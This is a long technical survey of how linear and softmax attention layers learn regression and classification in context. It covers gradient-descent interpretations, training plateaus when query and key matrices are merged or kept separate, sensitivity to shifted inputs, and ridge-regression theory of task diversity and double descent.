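$$\frac1d\,\mathbb{E}\,\|aSw - w\|^2 = a^2\Big(1 + \frac{d+1}{N}\Big) - 2a + 1$$

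On average $S$ is the identity, but it varies between contexts, so the average of $S^2$ is $1 + 6/20 = 1.3$ times the identity. The error is smallest at $a = 1/1.3 \approx 0.77$, where it equals $1 - 1/1.3$, or about 23%. A multiplier of 1 would make the predictions right on average but raise the error to 30%, so the best layer's predictions are too small on average.

Least squares makes no error here, because 20 noiseless examples determine the five regression coefficients. It computes $S^{-1}$ from the context and multiplies $\frac1N\sum_n y_n x_n$ by it, whereas the layer multiplies the same vector by a matrix fixed during training.

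### When gradient flow gets there

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, proved that gradient flow on the population loss can reach the optimum. They allow the inputs any covariance $\Lambda$, and the layer then converges to

$$A = \Gamma^{-1}, \qquad \Gamma = \Big(1 + \frac1N\Big)\Lambda + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)}{N}\, I$$

In the example, $\Gamma$ is $1.05 + 0.25 = 1.3$ times the identity. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) independently derived the same optimum in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*.

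When the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, a plain gradient step estimates $\Lambda w$ instead of $w$, even with unlimited examples. Multiplying by $\Gamma^{-1}$ mostly corrects this, but less so in directions where the inputs vary little. Suppose four of the five directions have variance 1 and the fifth has variance 0.1. With 20 examples, the estimate of $w$ averages 80% of the true value along the first four and 32% along the fifth.

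The loss is not convex, since $v$ multiplies $Q$, and the proof needs particular starting weights:

- $u$ and $r$ start at zero, and they then remain there.
- $v$ starts at a positive number $\sigma$, and $Q$ at $\sigma P$, where $P$ is a symmetric matrix of Frobenius norm 1 with no negative eigenvalues.
- $\sigma^2\,\|\Gamma\|\,\sqrt d < 2$, where $\|\Gamma\|$ is the largest eigenvalue of $\Gamma$.

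The second condition gives $v$ and $Q$ the same size, and gradient flow preserves this balance. The third ensures that the layer starts with a lower loss than a model that always predicts zero. Gradient flow never raises the loss, so $v$ can't pass through zero, where the layer would always predict zero. In the example, any $\sigma$ below 0.83 is small enough.

These weights already have the right pattern of zeros, and Zhang, Frei and Bartlett leave open whether training from other random starts reaches the same solution. The experiments of von Oswald and colleagues suggest that it does when the initial weights are small. Bai and Huang avoid the difficulty by fixing the value matrix, which makes the loss convex in the remaining weights. Merging the query and key matrices also changes the path that training takes to the solution, but not the solution itself.

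### Changed inputs

Because training fixes $A$ in advance, the layer relies on the inputs having the covariance they had in training. Suppose every input in the example doubles at test time, in the context and in the query. The covariance $S$ quadruples and $a$ stays at 0.77, so the average prediction is $4 \times 0.77 \approx 3.1$ times the right answer. The same formulas give the effect of other changes:

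| Change at test time | Average prediction, relative to the right answer | Squared error, relative to the variance of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 23% |
| Unlimited examples in the context | 0.77 | 5% |
| Hidden vector $w$ doubled | 0.77 | 23% |
| Query input doubled, context unchanged | 0.77 | 23% |
| All inputs halved | 0.19 | 66% |
| All inputs doubled | 3.1 | 715% |

Least squares is exact in every row. With doubled inputs, the layer's error is about seven times that of a model that always predicts zero. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett also show that a layer trained on short contexts keeps some error no matter how many examples it receives at test time, as the second row illustrates. That error shrinks as $1/N^2$, where $N$ is the training context length, while the error from a short test context shrinks more slowly, as $1/M$, where $M$ is the test context length.

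Gradient descent with a fixed step size has the same weakness. When von Oswald and colleagues changed the range of the inputs, the trained layer's loss rose along with the loss of the gradient step tuned to the original range.

More varied training data don't remove the weakness. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett let each context have its own diagonal covariance, with variances drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1. Gradient flow still finds the best single matrix, but no single matrix suits all contexts. For very long contexts, the best multiplier is $\mathbb{E}[\lambda^2]/\mathbb{E}[\lambda^3] = 2/6$, where $\lambda$ is the variance in one direction. On average, the prediction is then a third of the right answer, and a third of the variance in the targets remains unexplained.

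They also trained fuller transformers, with the GPT-2 architecture, on regression in 20 dimensions. Models trained with one covariance handled varied covariances of similar size but failed when the variances were four or nine times as large. Training on varied covariances helped, though at nine times the variance the models still did worse than least squares. The weakness is thus milder in these transformers than in the linear layer. Unlike the layer's error, theirs jumped on contexts longer than those in training. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett suspect this happened because the position vectors beyond the training length had never been trained.

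### More layers

A second layer can take a second step because the first one updates the label of every token. In the construction of von Oswald and colleagues, each label $y_n$ becomes the residual $y_n - w_1^\top x_n$, where $w_1$ is the estimate after one step. Summing residuals times inputs gives the gradient at $w_1$, up to sign, so the next layer continues from there. Ahn and colleagues prove that a stack of such layers computes

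$$w_{\ell+1} = w_\ell - A_\ell\, \nabla L(w_\ell), \qquad w_0 = 0$$

with a separate matrix $A_\ell$ for each layer. In the worked example, the best two step sizes are about 0.52 and 1.25, and together they reduce the unexplained share from 23% to about 7%.

The theory of training is much weaker for these deeper models. Ahn and colleagues consider inputs with covariance $\Sigma$ and tasks with covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$. They show that the gradient of the training loss can be made arbitrarily small with every $A_\ell$ a multiple of $\Sigma^{-1}$. Such weights are therefore candidate solutions, but the theorem doesn't establish that they are optimal or that training reaches them. In an experiment with three layers, five dimensions and 20 examples, the trained matrices approached multiples of $\Sigma^{-1}$, and the loss fell almost to zero.

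Layers that can also change the inputs do better than plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues found that trained models with two and five layers closely matched a variant they call GD++. Between steps, GD++ multiplies each input by $I - \gamma XX^\top$, where the columns of $X$ are the context inputs and $\gamma$ is a tuned number. This shrinks the directions in which the inputs vary most, so that one step size suits all directions better. The correction depends on the covariance of the context inputs, unlike the fixed matrix of the one-layer model.

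### What softmax changes

All these results place $x_n$ and $y_n$ in the same token, the format that Sander and colleagues criticize. Von Oswald and colleagues also trained a two-layer model with inputs and labels in separate tokens. Its first layer learned to join each input with its label, and its second performed one gradient step, but training took about ten times as long. They could train it only with softmax in the first layer, which suggests that softmax matters for copying, where attention has to select one position.

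For the estimation itself, softmax may add nothing. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, and the attention score of example $n$ is $z^\top x_n$. In a very long context, softmax attention returns the average input

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[x\, e^{z^\top x}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{z^\top x}\big]} = \Sigma z$$

Linear attention returns $\mathbb{E}[xx^\top]z = \Sigma z$. *Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning* (2026) uses this identity to extend a result from linear to softmax attention. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) compares how linear and softmax attention train on this regression task. Since their predictions agree in the large-prompt limit, softmax attention must also overshoot when the inputs double.

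Softmax can hurt performance in short contexts. When scores are small, each softmax weight is roughly $1/N$ plus a small correction, so the output includes the plain average of the labels, which doesn't help predict the query's label. A second head with opposite signs can cancel that average. Ahn and colleagues report that in earlier experiments, softmax models usually did worse on linear regression and needed more heads to match linear attention, which this may explain.

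Classification is different. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, placed five hidden class vectors at random on a unit sphere for each context and labelled 100 examples by the nearest one. Linear attention again learned one gradient step from zero, now on the loss of a linear classifier. Its score for class $j$ is proportional to the sum of $x_n^\top x_q$ over the examples of that class. The softmax score is

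$$c\;\frac{\sum_{n \in j} e^{x_n^\top x_q/h^2}}{\sum_{n} e^{x_n^\top x_q/h^2}}$$

with two effective parameters, $c$ and $h$. For vectors of length one, $e^{x_n^\top x_q/h^2}$ is proportional to $e^{-\|x_n - x_q\|^2/2h^2}$, a Gaussian kernel of width $h$. Dragutinović and colleagues therefore describe softmax attention as a gradient step in the kernel's feature space. The denominator makes the step smaller when many examples are close to the query.

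The kernel lets the layer concentrate on near neighbours. Under linear attention, many fairly close examples of the wrong class can outweigh a few very close ones of the right class, even when the query itself is among the examples. Concentrating on near neighbours helps little in regression, because an example at $-x_q$ is as informative as one at $x_q$.

Dragutinović and colleagues removed each advantage in turn to separate their effects. A softmax layer with its kernel width fixed at an unsuitable value gained little from the adaptive step. A kernel step with the best width but a constant step size was about as accurate as full softmax attention, but had a higher loss because it was less confident in its answers. The width therefore accounts for most of the gain in accuracy, while the adaptive step makes the model's confidence more appropriate. Some softmax models instead learned to attend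 to the most distant examples and rule out their classes.

The advantage doesn't always hold, even in classification. *In-context classification* (2026) compared a trained softmax block with the theory for linear attention, and the softmax block had lower loss in one setting and higher loss in another.

### When tasks do not average to zero

A gradient step from zero suits tasks that are centred on zero. In *The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent*, Xie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) instead draw $w$ around a fixed vector $w_\star$. For such tasks, it is better to start at $w_\star$ and use the context only to correct it. In the worked example, starting from zero with a multiplier of 0.77 adds 23% of $\|w_\star\|^2$ to the error, which doubles the total error if $\|w_\star\|^2 = 5$.

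Linear attention can't easily make this change. Its values can contain the residuals $y_n - w_\star^\top x_n$, which give the right correction, but the prediction also needs the starting guess $w_\star^\top x_q$. That guess depends only on the query, while every term in the layer's output also involves the examples. Xie and colleagues trained layers with up to $d+1$ heads and proved that adding more can't help. The loss still exceeded that of a gradient step from $w_\star$ by an amount proportional to $\|w_\star\|^2$. Replacing the zero in the query token with a trained guess $g^\top x_q$ closed this gap with a single head.

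The experiments, with ten examples in ten dimensions, are better evidence than the accompanying theorem. The theorem states that for infinitely long contexts and a nonzero average task $w_\star$, the gradient of the loss is never zero. But in that limit, one gradient descent step from zero with multiplier 1 recovers every $w$ exactly. The loss and its gradient are then both zero, so the gap occurs only in short contexts.

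### Dividing by the context's own variance

Linear attention falls short of least squares because it can't divide by a quantity computed from the context. Ordinary transformers have a component that divides, layer normalization, which rescales each vector by the standard deviation of its own entries. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, uses it to compute least squares for one input and an intercept. The prediction is

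$$\hat y_q = \bar y + \frac{C}{V}\,(x_q - \bar x)$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages in the context, $V$ is the variance of the inputs and $C$ their covariance with the labels. The first of two linear attention layers subtracts the averages. The second writes $V$ and $-V$ into two entries of each vector and a very small multiple of $C(x_n - \bar x)$ into the others. The standard deviation of the vector is then almost exactly proportional to $V$, so normalization performs the division. Such a model should cope with doubled inputs, because $V$ and $C$ would change with them.

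Training usually finds a different solution. Hagiwara trained ten models of this size to match least squares predictions, with a penalty that favours weights of zero. All ten predicted accurately, but the correlation between the normalization factor and $1/V$ across 1,000 new contexts exceeded 0.9 in only two. The most accurate model had a correlation of 0.51, and how it computes its answer is unknown.

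## How merging or fixing the query and key matrices changes training

Merging the query and key matrices does not change the solution linear attention reaches on the regression task, but it can change the order and timing of what the layer learns. Much of the difference comes from how many trained factors are multiplied together.

### One, two and three factors

Suppose gradient flow minimizes the loss $\tfrac12(1-w)^2$ over a single number $w$. Starting from $w = 0$, the solution is $w(t) = 1 - e^{-t}$, which reaches one half at $t = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

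If we replace $w$ with a product $ab$, where both factors start at 0.01, the product $m = ab$ follows the equation $dm/dt = 2m(1-m)$ from the earlier example of the score $kq$. It starts at 0.0001 and reaches one half at about $t = 4.6$. With three equal factors, each one follows $da/dt = a^2(1-a^3)$. This is close to $a^2$ while $a$ is small, so the wait before $a$ grows large is roughly $1/a(0)$.

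| Trained factors | Time to reach 1/2, starting at 0.01 | Time to reach 1/2, starting at 0.001 | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Two | 4.6 | 6.9 | 2.2 |
| Three | 99 | 999 | 2.0 |

The rise takes about equally long in all three cases. Additional factors only add a long delay before it, which makes the rise look abrupt.

These equations are exact for the simplest case of linear attention, with one input dimension of variance 1 and a very long context. The two-factor equation applies when a value weight multiplies a merged query-key weight. The three-factor equation applies when the value, key and query weights are separate and equal in size. If the query and key weights are merged and the value weight is fixed, only one factor remains.

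Fixing the query matrix to the identity, as Bietti and colleagues do, has the same effect as merging. If the query matrix is fixed at a matrix $R$, the product $W_K^\top R$ changes at the rate $-G R^\top R$, where $G$ is the gradient for a merged matrix. This rate equals $-G$, as with merging, when $R$ is the identity or any rotation. Other choices of $R$ speed up learning in some directions and slow it in others.

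Using a single parameter in place of a product of two can also change how long training takes. In the recall model of Muşat and colleagues, the matching strength $\beta$ takes a time of about $N^2$ to reach one half, where $N$ is the context length. If $\beta$ were a product of two numbers that both start at 0.01, the same approximate equations would give about $8.5N^2$. The time would still grow quadratically with context length, but the constant would depend on the starting weights.

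### The same layer in two forms

Zhang and colleagues compare the merged and separate forms on linear regression with noiseless labels and inputs of covariance $\Lambda$. As before, the layer multiplies $\frac1N\sum_n y_n x_n$ by a matrix $A$ to estimate the hidden vector. With $H$ attention heads, the two forms build this matrix as

$$A_{\text{merged}} = \sum_{i=1}^{H} v_i\, U_i, \qquad A_{\text{separate}} = \sum_{i=1}^{H} v_i \sum_{r=1}^{R} k_{i,r}\, q_{i,r}^\top$$

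Here $v_i$ is the head's weight on the label, $U_i$ is its merged $d \times d$ matrix, and $k_{i,r}$ and $q_{i,r}$ are the rows of its key and query matrices. The number of rows $R$ is called the head's rank. In practice heads are narrow, and $RH$ usually equals $d$, which is enough for the separate form to produce any matrix $A$. Both forms can therefore compute the same functions.

If we treat the products of each entry of $\frac1N\sum_n y_n x_n$ with each entry of $x_q$ as the input, the merged form is a two-layer linear network and the separate form is a sum of three-layer linear networks. Theorists have studied such networks for more than a decade, and much of what they proved applies here.

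### One drop with a merged matrix

The merged form has two kinds of fixed points, one with all weights at zero and one at the best solution. Training from small random weights starts near the first and ends at the second. When all inputs have variance 1 and the starting weights are very small, the layer computes $\sigma(t)$ times the plain gradient step throughout training, with

$$\sigma(t) = \frac{e^{2\sqrt d\, t}}{\left(1 + \frac{d+1}{N}\right)\left(e^{2\sqrt d\, t} - 1\right) + \sqrt d / \varepsilon^2}$$

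where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the starting weights and time is in units of the inverse learning rate. This is an S-shaped curve like the two-factor product. In the earlier example with five dimensions and 20 examples, it levels off at $1/1.3 \approx 0.77$, the best multiplier.

Nobody has a full solution for inputs with unequal variances, but Zhang and colleagues estimate the length of the plateau as $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ divided by the Frobenius norm of $\Lambda^2$. The loss still drops only once, because the value weight multiplies every entry of the merged matrix. Once that weight has grown, the remaining entries each behave like the single number $w$ and grow without a separate plateau. Adding heads changes little because all the heads learn multiples of the same matrix.

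### One direction at a time with separate matrices

With separate query and key matrices of rank one, the layer has $2^d$ fixed points, counting those that compute the same function as one. Each corresponds to a different subset of the $d$ principal components of the inputs, the perpendicular directions along which the inputs vary independently. From small starting weights, training visits only $d+1$ of these fixed points, adding one component at a time in order of decreasing variance.

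The heads learn the components in order of variance, largest first, because of how a head grows while its weights are small. Its key and query vectors amplify each other, and along a component with variance $\lambda$ they grow at a rate proportional to $\lambda^2$. The component with the largest variance therefore soon dominates both vectors. Once the head has learned that component, little error remains along it, so the other heads receive almost no gradient from it and grow along the next component instead.

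Zhang and colleagues then assume that a growing head points exactly along its component, with value, key and query of equal size $v$. Gradient flow reduces to

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \lambda^2 v^2 - \lambda^3\left(1 + \frac{1 + \mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)/\lambda}{N}\right) v^5$$

For $\lambda = 1$ and a very long context, this is the three-factor equation above. The assumption of equal sizes is well founded, because gradient flow keeps the differences between the squared lengths of a head's value, key and query constant for any loss function. If all three lengths start near zero, they stay nearly equal. The assumption that the head points along a single component is an approximation, suggested by simulations and a calculation for small weights.

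The main simulation had four heads, 31 examples and four components with variances 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The loss started at 1, and the theory predicts later plateaus at about 0.64, 0.38, 0.21 and 0.14. The simulation matched these values well, and the key vectors aligned with the components in the predicted order. Later plateaus tended to last longer, because a head takes time proportional to $1/\lambda^2$ to learn a component with variance $\lambda$. Their timing also varied more between random seeds.

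At each plateau, the unmerged layer approximately performs principal component regression, predicting with only the components it has learned so far. A merged layer at the same loss would have a partial estimate in several directions. Stopping training early would therefore leave the two layers with different prediction rules, even though they would reach the same end point if training continued.

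### Wide heads and large starting weights

The number of visible plateaus depends on the rank of the heads. In simulations with eight components, the loss had eight clear plateaus at rank one, four at rank two and two at rank four. All rows of a head share one value weight. Once the first row has made that weight large, the next row's contribution is effectively a product of two small numbers instead of three, so its plateau is brief. A full-rank head should therefore have one long plateau, even with separate key and query matrices. Rank thus largely explains why the loss drops once in some models and many times in others. Merging is associated with a single drop because a merged matrix normally has full rank.

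At rank one, the loss could still fall in steps separated by plateaus when some components had the same variance, because random starting weights put some heads ahead of others.

Shrinking the starting weights lengthens the first plateau much more in the separate form than in the merged form. In the simulation with four components, starting weights of 0.01 give an estimated first plateau of about 25 time units for the merged form and 625 for the separate one. Making the weights a thousand times smaller multiplies the first estimate by 2.5 and the second by 1,000. With large starting weights, the plateaus disappeared in both forms and the loss decayed exponentially, as in lazy training. Intermediate weights produced a mixture of plateaus and exponential decay, which Zhang and colleagues consider closer to practice.

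The optimiser probably matters too, since this theory assumes plain gradient descent. An idealised version of Adam, the adaptive method from which AdamW derives, would move every weight at the same constant speed regardless of the size of its gradient. If each factor started at 0.01, a product of two factors would reach one half after 0.70 time units and a product of three after 0.78. The long initial plateau would disappear, and the number of factors would have little effect on the timing. Plateaus may persist in practice because real gradients are noisy, but differences in their length found with gradient descent may not carry over to models trained with Adam.

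### Checks with softmax and other data

Zhang and colleagues repeated the two main simulations with softmax added and everything else unchanged. In six runs with different random starts, the merged form again had one abrupt drop in loss, and the separate form with rank one had several, with stretches of much slower training between them. The difference therefore doesn't depend on removing softmax. The comparison covers only the shape of the loss curve and doesn't establish whether softmax heads learn the same components in the same order.

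*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) studies softmax attention layers with several heads trained on this task. From random starting weights, the combined query-key matrices became nearly diagonal early in training and stayed that way. The heads also split into a positive and a negative group, which fits the earlier explanation that heads with opposite signs can cancel the unhelpful average of the labels. Unlike linear attention, these models worked well on contexts longer than those in training.

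Two further checks used linear attention. In the first, with 32 and 64 input dimensions, the curves were noisier but had similar shapes. In the second, the loss counted predictions after every example, and the only change to the theory was replacing $1/N$ with its average over all context lengths. In the simulation with four components, this change raises the predicted final loss from 0.14 to about 0.38 but doesn't affect the number of drops.

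The theory does not cover in-weights learning. Zhang and colleagues gave a share of the training sequences the same hidden vector, so that the merged layer could store it. Terms that stay at zero for purely random tasks can then grow, so the equations above no longer describe the layer. The larger the share of these sequences, the lower the training loss right after the first drop.

### A layer with no plateau

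Bai and Huang remove one more factor by fixing the value matrix to the identity. The loss is then quadratic in the trained weights, so under gradient flow it always falls fastest at the start. Because the loss never plateaus before dropping, this model can't explain why in-context learning often appears abruptly. However, the trained weights can start at exactly zero, and the solution holds for a finite training set, whereas Zhang and colleagues assume unlimited data.

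Every training sequence has its own hidden vector, so the number of sequences $P$ is also the task diversity. With ten input dimensions and 100 examples per sequence, the model has 110 trained weights that affect its prediction. When it was trained on ten sequences, it fitted them almost perfectly, but its error on new tasks rose. With 100 sequences, that error fell throughout training. Inputs with more dimensions required more sequences to reach the same error, and longer contexts lowered the error.

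The exact solution traces this to how fast each direction in weight space learns. Suppose there is no weight penalty and only the $d^2$ weights that linear regression needs are trained. For large $d$, the nonzero learning rates of the different directions are then proportional to numbers between

$$\left(1 - \sqrt{d^2/P}\right)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \left(1 + \sqrt{d^2/P}\right)^2$$

With four times as many sequences as weights, the learning rates range from 0.25 to 2.25, so the slowest direction takes nine times as long as the fastest. With unlimited sequences, all directions learn equally fast and each follows the curve of the single number $w$. With fewer sequences than weights, $d^2 - P$ directions receive no gradient. The worst case for speed is $P = d^2$, where every direction is trainable but the slowest rate in the simulations was around $10^{-7}$.

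Bai and Huang also use methods from statistical physics to predict the errors that remain after training with random noise settles. Their predictions closely matched simulations of the same model they had solved, which supports the calculation but doesn't show that it applies to other transformers.

Mainali and Teixeira (2025) solve the training of a linear model, then derive measures from the solution and apply them to nonlinear transformers. Bai and Huang describe their result as a closed-form solution for regression with vector outputs that does not require an infinitely large model.

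### Does linear attention train like an ordinary transformer?

Theorists who use linear attention often cite *Linear Attention Is (Maybe) All You Need (to Understand Transformer Optimization)* (Ahn, Yun and colleagues, 2023), which studies how hard linear attention models are to train. The team shares members with the group that derived the preconditioned gradient steps described earlier. It trained a three-layer linear attention model with merged matrices on five-dimensional regression and compared its measurements with published ones for ordinary transformers. The inputs were either Gaussian, with 20 or 5 examples per context, or heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values were fairly common.

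| Measurement | Reported for ordinary transformers | Linear attention model |
|---|---|---|
| Training speed | Adam beats SGD | Same in all three settings, by varying margins |
| Gradient noise at the start | Heavy-tailed | Heavy-tailed |
| Largest curvature of the loss divided by the median curvature | Higher with SGD than with Adam, by a factor of 1.4 to 3.5 | Higher with SGD, by a factor of 1.6 to 9.6 |
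| Curvature along the direction of each step | Lower with Adam | Lower with Adam |
| Curvature grows with the gradient | Not specific to transformers | Present to some extent |

The resemblance is qualitative. The factor of 9.6 comes from the heavy-tailed inputs and has a standard deviation of 13.3, so the ranges in the third row are only loosely comparable. The first row is still informative, because Adam has little advantage over SGD on convolutional networks trained on images. Adam's advantage also appears in a model without softmax or feed-forward layers, so neither is necessary for it. The experiments don't establish that attention is necessary, because that would require comparing the model with a linear network that multiplies as many matrices but has no attention.

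Ahn and colleagues also used the small model to test whether heavy-tailed gradient noise explains Adam's advantage, as some researchers believe. When they made the inputs less heavy-tailed, the noise became less heavy-tailed and both optimisers became faster, but Adam's relative advantage stayed about the same. Noise is therefore probably not the whole cause, which fits earlier experiments on ordinary transformers where the advantage persisted without any sampling noise. Adding layers widened the gap in loss between the two optimisers. This may be because each layer adds more factors to the product, which delays SGD more than Adam, as in the factor example.

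In one of their checks, replacing the merged matrix with separate query and key matrices gave "largely similar" loss curves. This seems to conflict with the results of Zhang and colleagues, but the two findings are compatible if the separate matrices were full-sized, as the merged ones were, because wide heads should have few visible plateaus. The starting weights and optimiser could also have hidden a difference.

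Later papers have repeated the conclusion more confidently than the evidence allows. *Context Collapse* (2026) justifies its use of linear attention by saying it "retains many essential behaviours observed in full transformers" and cites these measurements. Ahn and colleagues warn that their findings lack a solid theoretical foundation and that linear regression may not capture the features of language data. They measured which optimiser works better and how curved the loss is, so their results don't support predictions about when a particular ability appears or in what order a model learns the parts of a task. Both depend on the number of factors, the width of the heads and the starting weights.

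## Linear attention with limited training data and on nonlinear tasks

Most of the results on linear attention so far assume unlimited training data, with a new task in every sequence. Bai and Huang limit the number of sequences but still give each one its own task. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, vary the number of sequences and the number of tasks separately. They calculate the trained layer's error on both training tasks and new tasks, and so find how many training tasks it needs to generalize to new ones.

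### Pretraining as ridge regression

The tokens have the same form as before, with $N$ examples in the context and $d$ input dimensions. The hidden vectors of the $P$ training sequences come from a fixed pool of $K$ vectors, so $K$ is the task diversity. The noiseless answer $w^\top x_q$ has variance 1, and the labels have added noise of variance $\rho$.

As before, the only weights that affect the prediction are the last row $(u^\top, v)$ of the value matrix and the parts $Q$ and $r^\top$ of the merged query-key matrix. Lu and colleagues also set $u$ to zero. A nonzero $u$ would single out one direction, and neither the inputs nor the tasks favour any. (With few tasks this is an approximation, because a small pool favours some directions by chance.) The prediction is then

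$$\hat y_q = \sum_{i,j} \Gamma_{ij} H_{ij}, \qquad H = x_q \left[\; \frac{d}{N}\sum_n y_n x_n^\top \;\;\Big|\;\; \frac1N \sum_n y_n^2 \;\right], \qquad \Gamma = v\left[\; \frac{Q^\top}{d} \;\Big|\; r \;\right]$$

The feature matrix $H$ contains only data, and $\Gamma$ contains only weights. The last column of $H$ is almost the same multiple of $x_q$ in every long context, so the layer can use it to add a fixed guess, such as the prediction for the average task in the pool.

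If each of the $d(d+1)$ entries of $\Gamma$ counts as one trained weight, the prediction is linear in the weights. Pretraining is then ridge regression, with the entries of $H$ as inputs and the query's label as output:

$$\min_\Gamma \; \sum_{\mu=1}^{P} \Big(y_q^\mu - \sum_{i,j}\Gamma_{ij} H^\mu_{ij}\Big)^2 + \frac{P}{d}\,\lambda \sum_{i,j}\Gamma_{ij}^2$$

This problem has an exact solution. The solution describes the end of training but not the training dynamics before it, because treating $vQ$ as a single matrix removes the product of weights that causes plateaus.

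### The scaling limit

Estimating a hidden vector takes on the order of $d$ examples. Estimating how the tasks vary takes on the order of $d$ tasks, and fitting about $d^2$ weights takes on the order of $d^2$ sequences. Lu and colleagues therefore let $d$ go to infinity with three ratios held constant:

$$\alpha = \frac{N}{d}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{K}{d}, \qquad \tau = \frac{P}{d^2}$$

At $d = 100$, setting all three ratios to 2 means 200 examples per context, 200 tasks and 20,000 sequences. In the limit, the randomness of the data averages out and the error depends only on the three ratios, the noise and the weight penalty. Some steps of the derivation are not rigorous, but simulations at $d = 100$ fit the predicted curves.

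The general formula is long. With unlimited tasks, no weight penalty and $\tau > 1$, it simplifies to

$$\text{error} = \frac{\tau}{\tau-1}\left(\rho + \frac{q}{1+q}\right), \qquad q = \frac{1+\rho}{\alpha}$$

The expression in brackets is the error that remains with unlimited training sequences. For noiseless labels and four examples per dimension, it is 20%, close to the 23% in the earlier example with five dimensions and 20 examples. The factor in front is the increase in error from a limited training set. It doubles the error at $\tau = 2$ and raises it by 10% at $\tau = 11$.

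### Double descent

The error does not fall steadily as training sequences are added. For very long contexts and many tasks it is $1 - \tau + \rho/(1-\tau)$ below $\tau = 1$ and $\rho\tau/(\tau-1)$ above. With $\rho = 0.01$ this gives:

| Sequences per $d^2$ ($\tau$) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 2 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.52 | 0.20 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.011 |

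Statisticians call this shape double descent. At $\tau = 1$ the layer has as many weights as training sequences, so it can fit every training label, noise included, in essentially one way, which usually requires very large weights. A weight penalty flattens the peak. With fewer sequences, many exact fits exist, and the solution is the one with the smallest weights. An exact fit is impossible with more sequences, so the noise averages out. Short contexts act like label noise because they give only an imprecise estimate of $w$.

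*In-context classification* applies the same reduction to binary labels. Without a weight penalty, training has no finite solution until $\tau$ passes a threshold, which is 2 for purely random labels and higher when the labels depend on the inputs.

Double descent requires repeated training on a fixed dataset until the loss stops falling. Language models mostly train on each text only once, so Lu and colleagues don't expect double descent in them.

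### From training tasks to new tasks

To measure how far the layer depends on its training tasks, Lu and colleagues subtract its error on those tasks from its error on new ones. Ridge regression on the context alone has a gap of zero, since it uses no knowledge of the pool. For the trained layer with noiseless labels, very long contexts and many sequences, the gap is

$$\text{gap} = \begin{cases} 1 - \kappa & \kappa < 1 \\ 0 & \kappa > 1 \end{cases}$$

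The formula has a geometric explanation. A pool of 50 hidden vectors in 100 dimensions spans only 50 dimensions. Estimating $w$ in the other 50 doesn't reduce the training loss, so the layer doesn't learn to do it, and on average it misses half of each new task. Once the pool spans all directions, the layer learns to estimate $w$ in all of them. With shorter contexts the change is more gradual, and for large $\kappa$ the gap shrinks as $1/\kappa$.

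Lu and colleagues describe this as a transition from memorising tasks to learning in context, but the layer memorises only in a weak sense. It learns which directions the training tasks occupy, not the tasks themselves, and it estimates $w$ from the context even below $\kappa = 1$. Training on a small pool can also make predictions worse. For inputs like these, setting the square part of $\Gamma$ to the identity by hand would give good predictions on any task in a long context, without training.

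When there are fewer training tasks than dimensions, labels are noisy and there is no weight penalty, longer contexts can also make the error on new tasks grow without limit. In directions that no training task uses, $H$ contains only context noise, which shrinks as contexts get longer. The fit can then put huge weights on those directions with almost no increase in training error, but these weights cause large errors on new tasks that use those directions.

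### The transformer experiments behind the theory

Lu and colleagues wanted to explain results by Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. That team trained transformers with the GPT-2 architecture, eight layers deep, on regression in eight dimensions with up to 16 noisy examples. They compared the predictions with two ideal procedures. Ridge regression is the best one for new tasks. The best one for the training tasks is a memorising estimator that knows all $K$ hidden vectors and averages them according to how well each fits the context:

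$$\hat w = \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i\, w_i, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\rho}\sum_n (y_n - w_i^\top x_n)^2\Big)$$

With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer performed like the memorising estimator and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks it moved towards ridge regression, even though the memorising estimator would have minimised its training loss.

Raventós and colleagues define their threshold by the effect of extra training data. Below it, more sequences per task make the transformer's predictions less like ridge regression. Above it, they make them more like ridge regression, although the pool of tasks stays the same. In eight dimensions the threshold was between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks. Doubling the dimension roughly doubled it:

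| Dimensions | Transformer's threshold (tasks) | Tasks per dimension | Linear theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 16,400 | about 2,000 | 1 |
| 16 | about 32,800 | about 2,000 | 1 |
| 32 | about 65,500 | about 2,000 | 1 |

The linear growth matches the theory, but the constant is off by a factor of 2,000. Part of the difference comes from the definitions, since the transformer had already begun to diverge from the memorising estimator at about eight tasks per dimension. The linear layer can also store less. In eight dimensions it has 72 weights, far too few for thousands of hidden vectors, while a deep transformer can store many of them. The experiments suggest that the transformer's threshold depends on this ability. A smaller transformer with four layers had a threshold between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$, and making it wider or deeper raised the threshold. Weight decay, which penalises large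 weights, lowered the threshold but also reduced accuracy somewhat.

The shared linear growth may have two different causes. In the theory, the tasks need to span all $d$ directions. Eight tasks are enough for this in eight dimensions, but the transformer still tended to memorise with a thousand times as many.

The ridge regression solution also does not describe how training unfolds over time. Below the threshold, smaller transformers first moved towards ridge regression and later back towards the memorising estimator, much as induction heads emerged and faded in the Markov chain experiments. The turning point came later with more tasks, roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{K}$.

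### Tests on softmax transformers

Lu and colleagues tested fuller models: linear attention with separate query, key and value matrices, softmax attention alone, and two or three blocks of softmax attention with nonlinear feed-forward layers. They trained each with Adam on a fixed dataset until the training loss leveled off.

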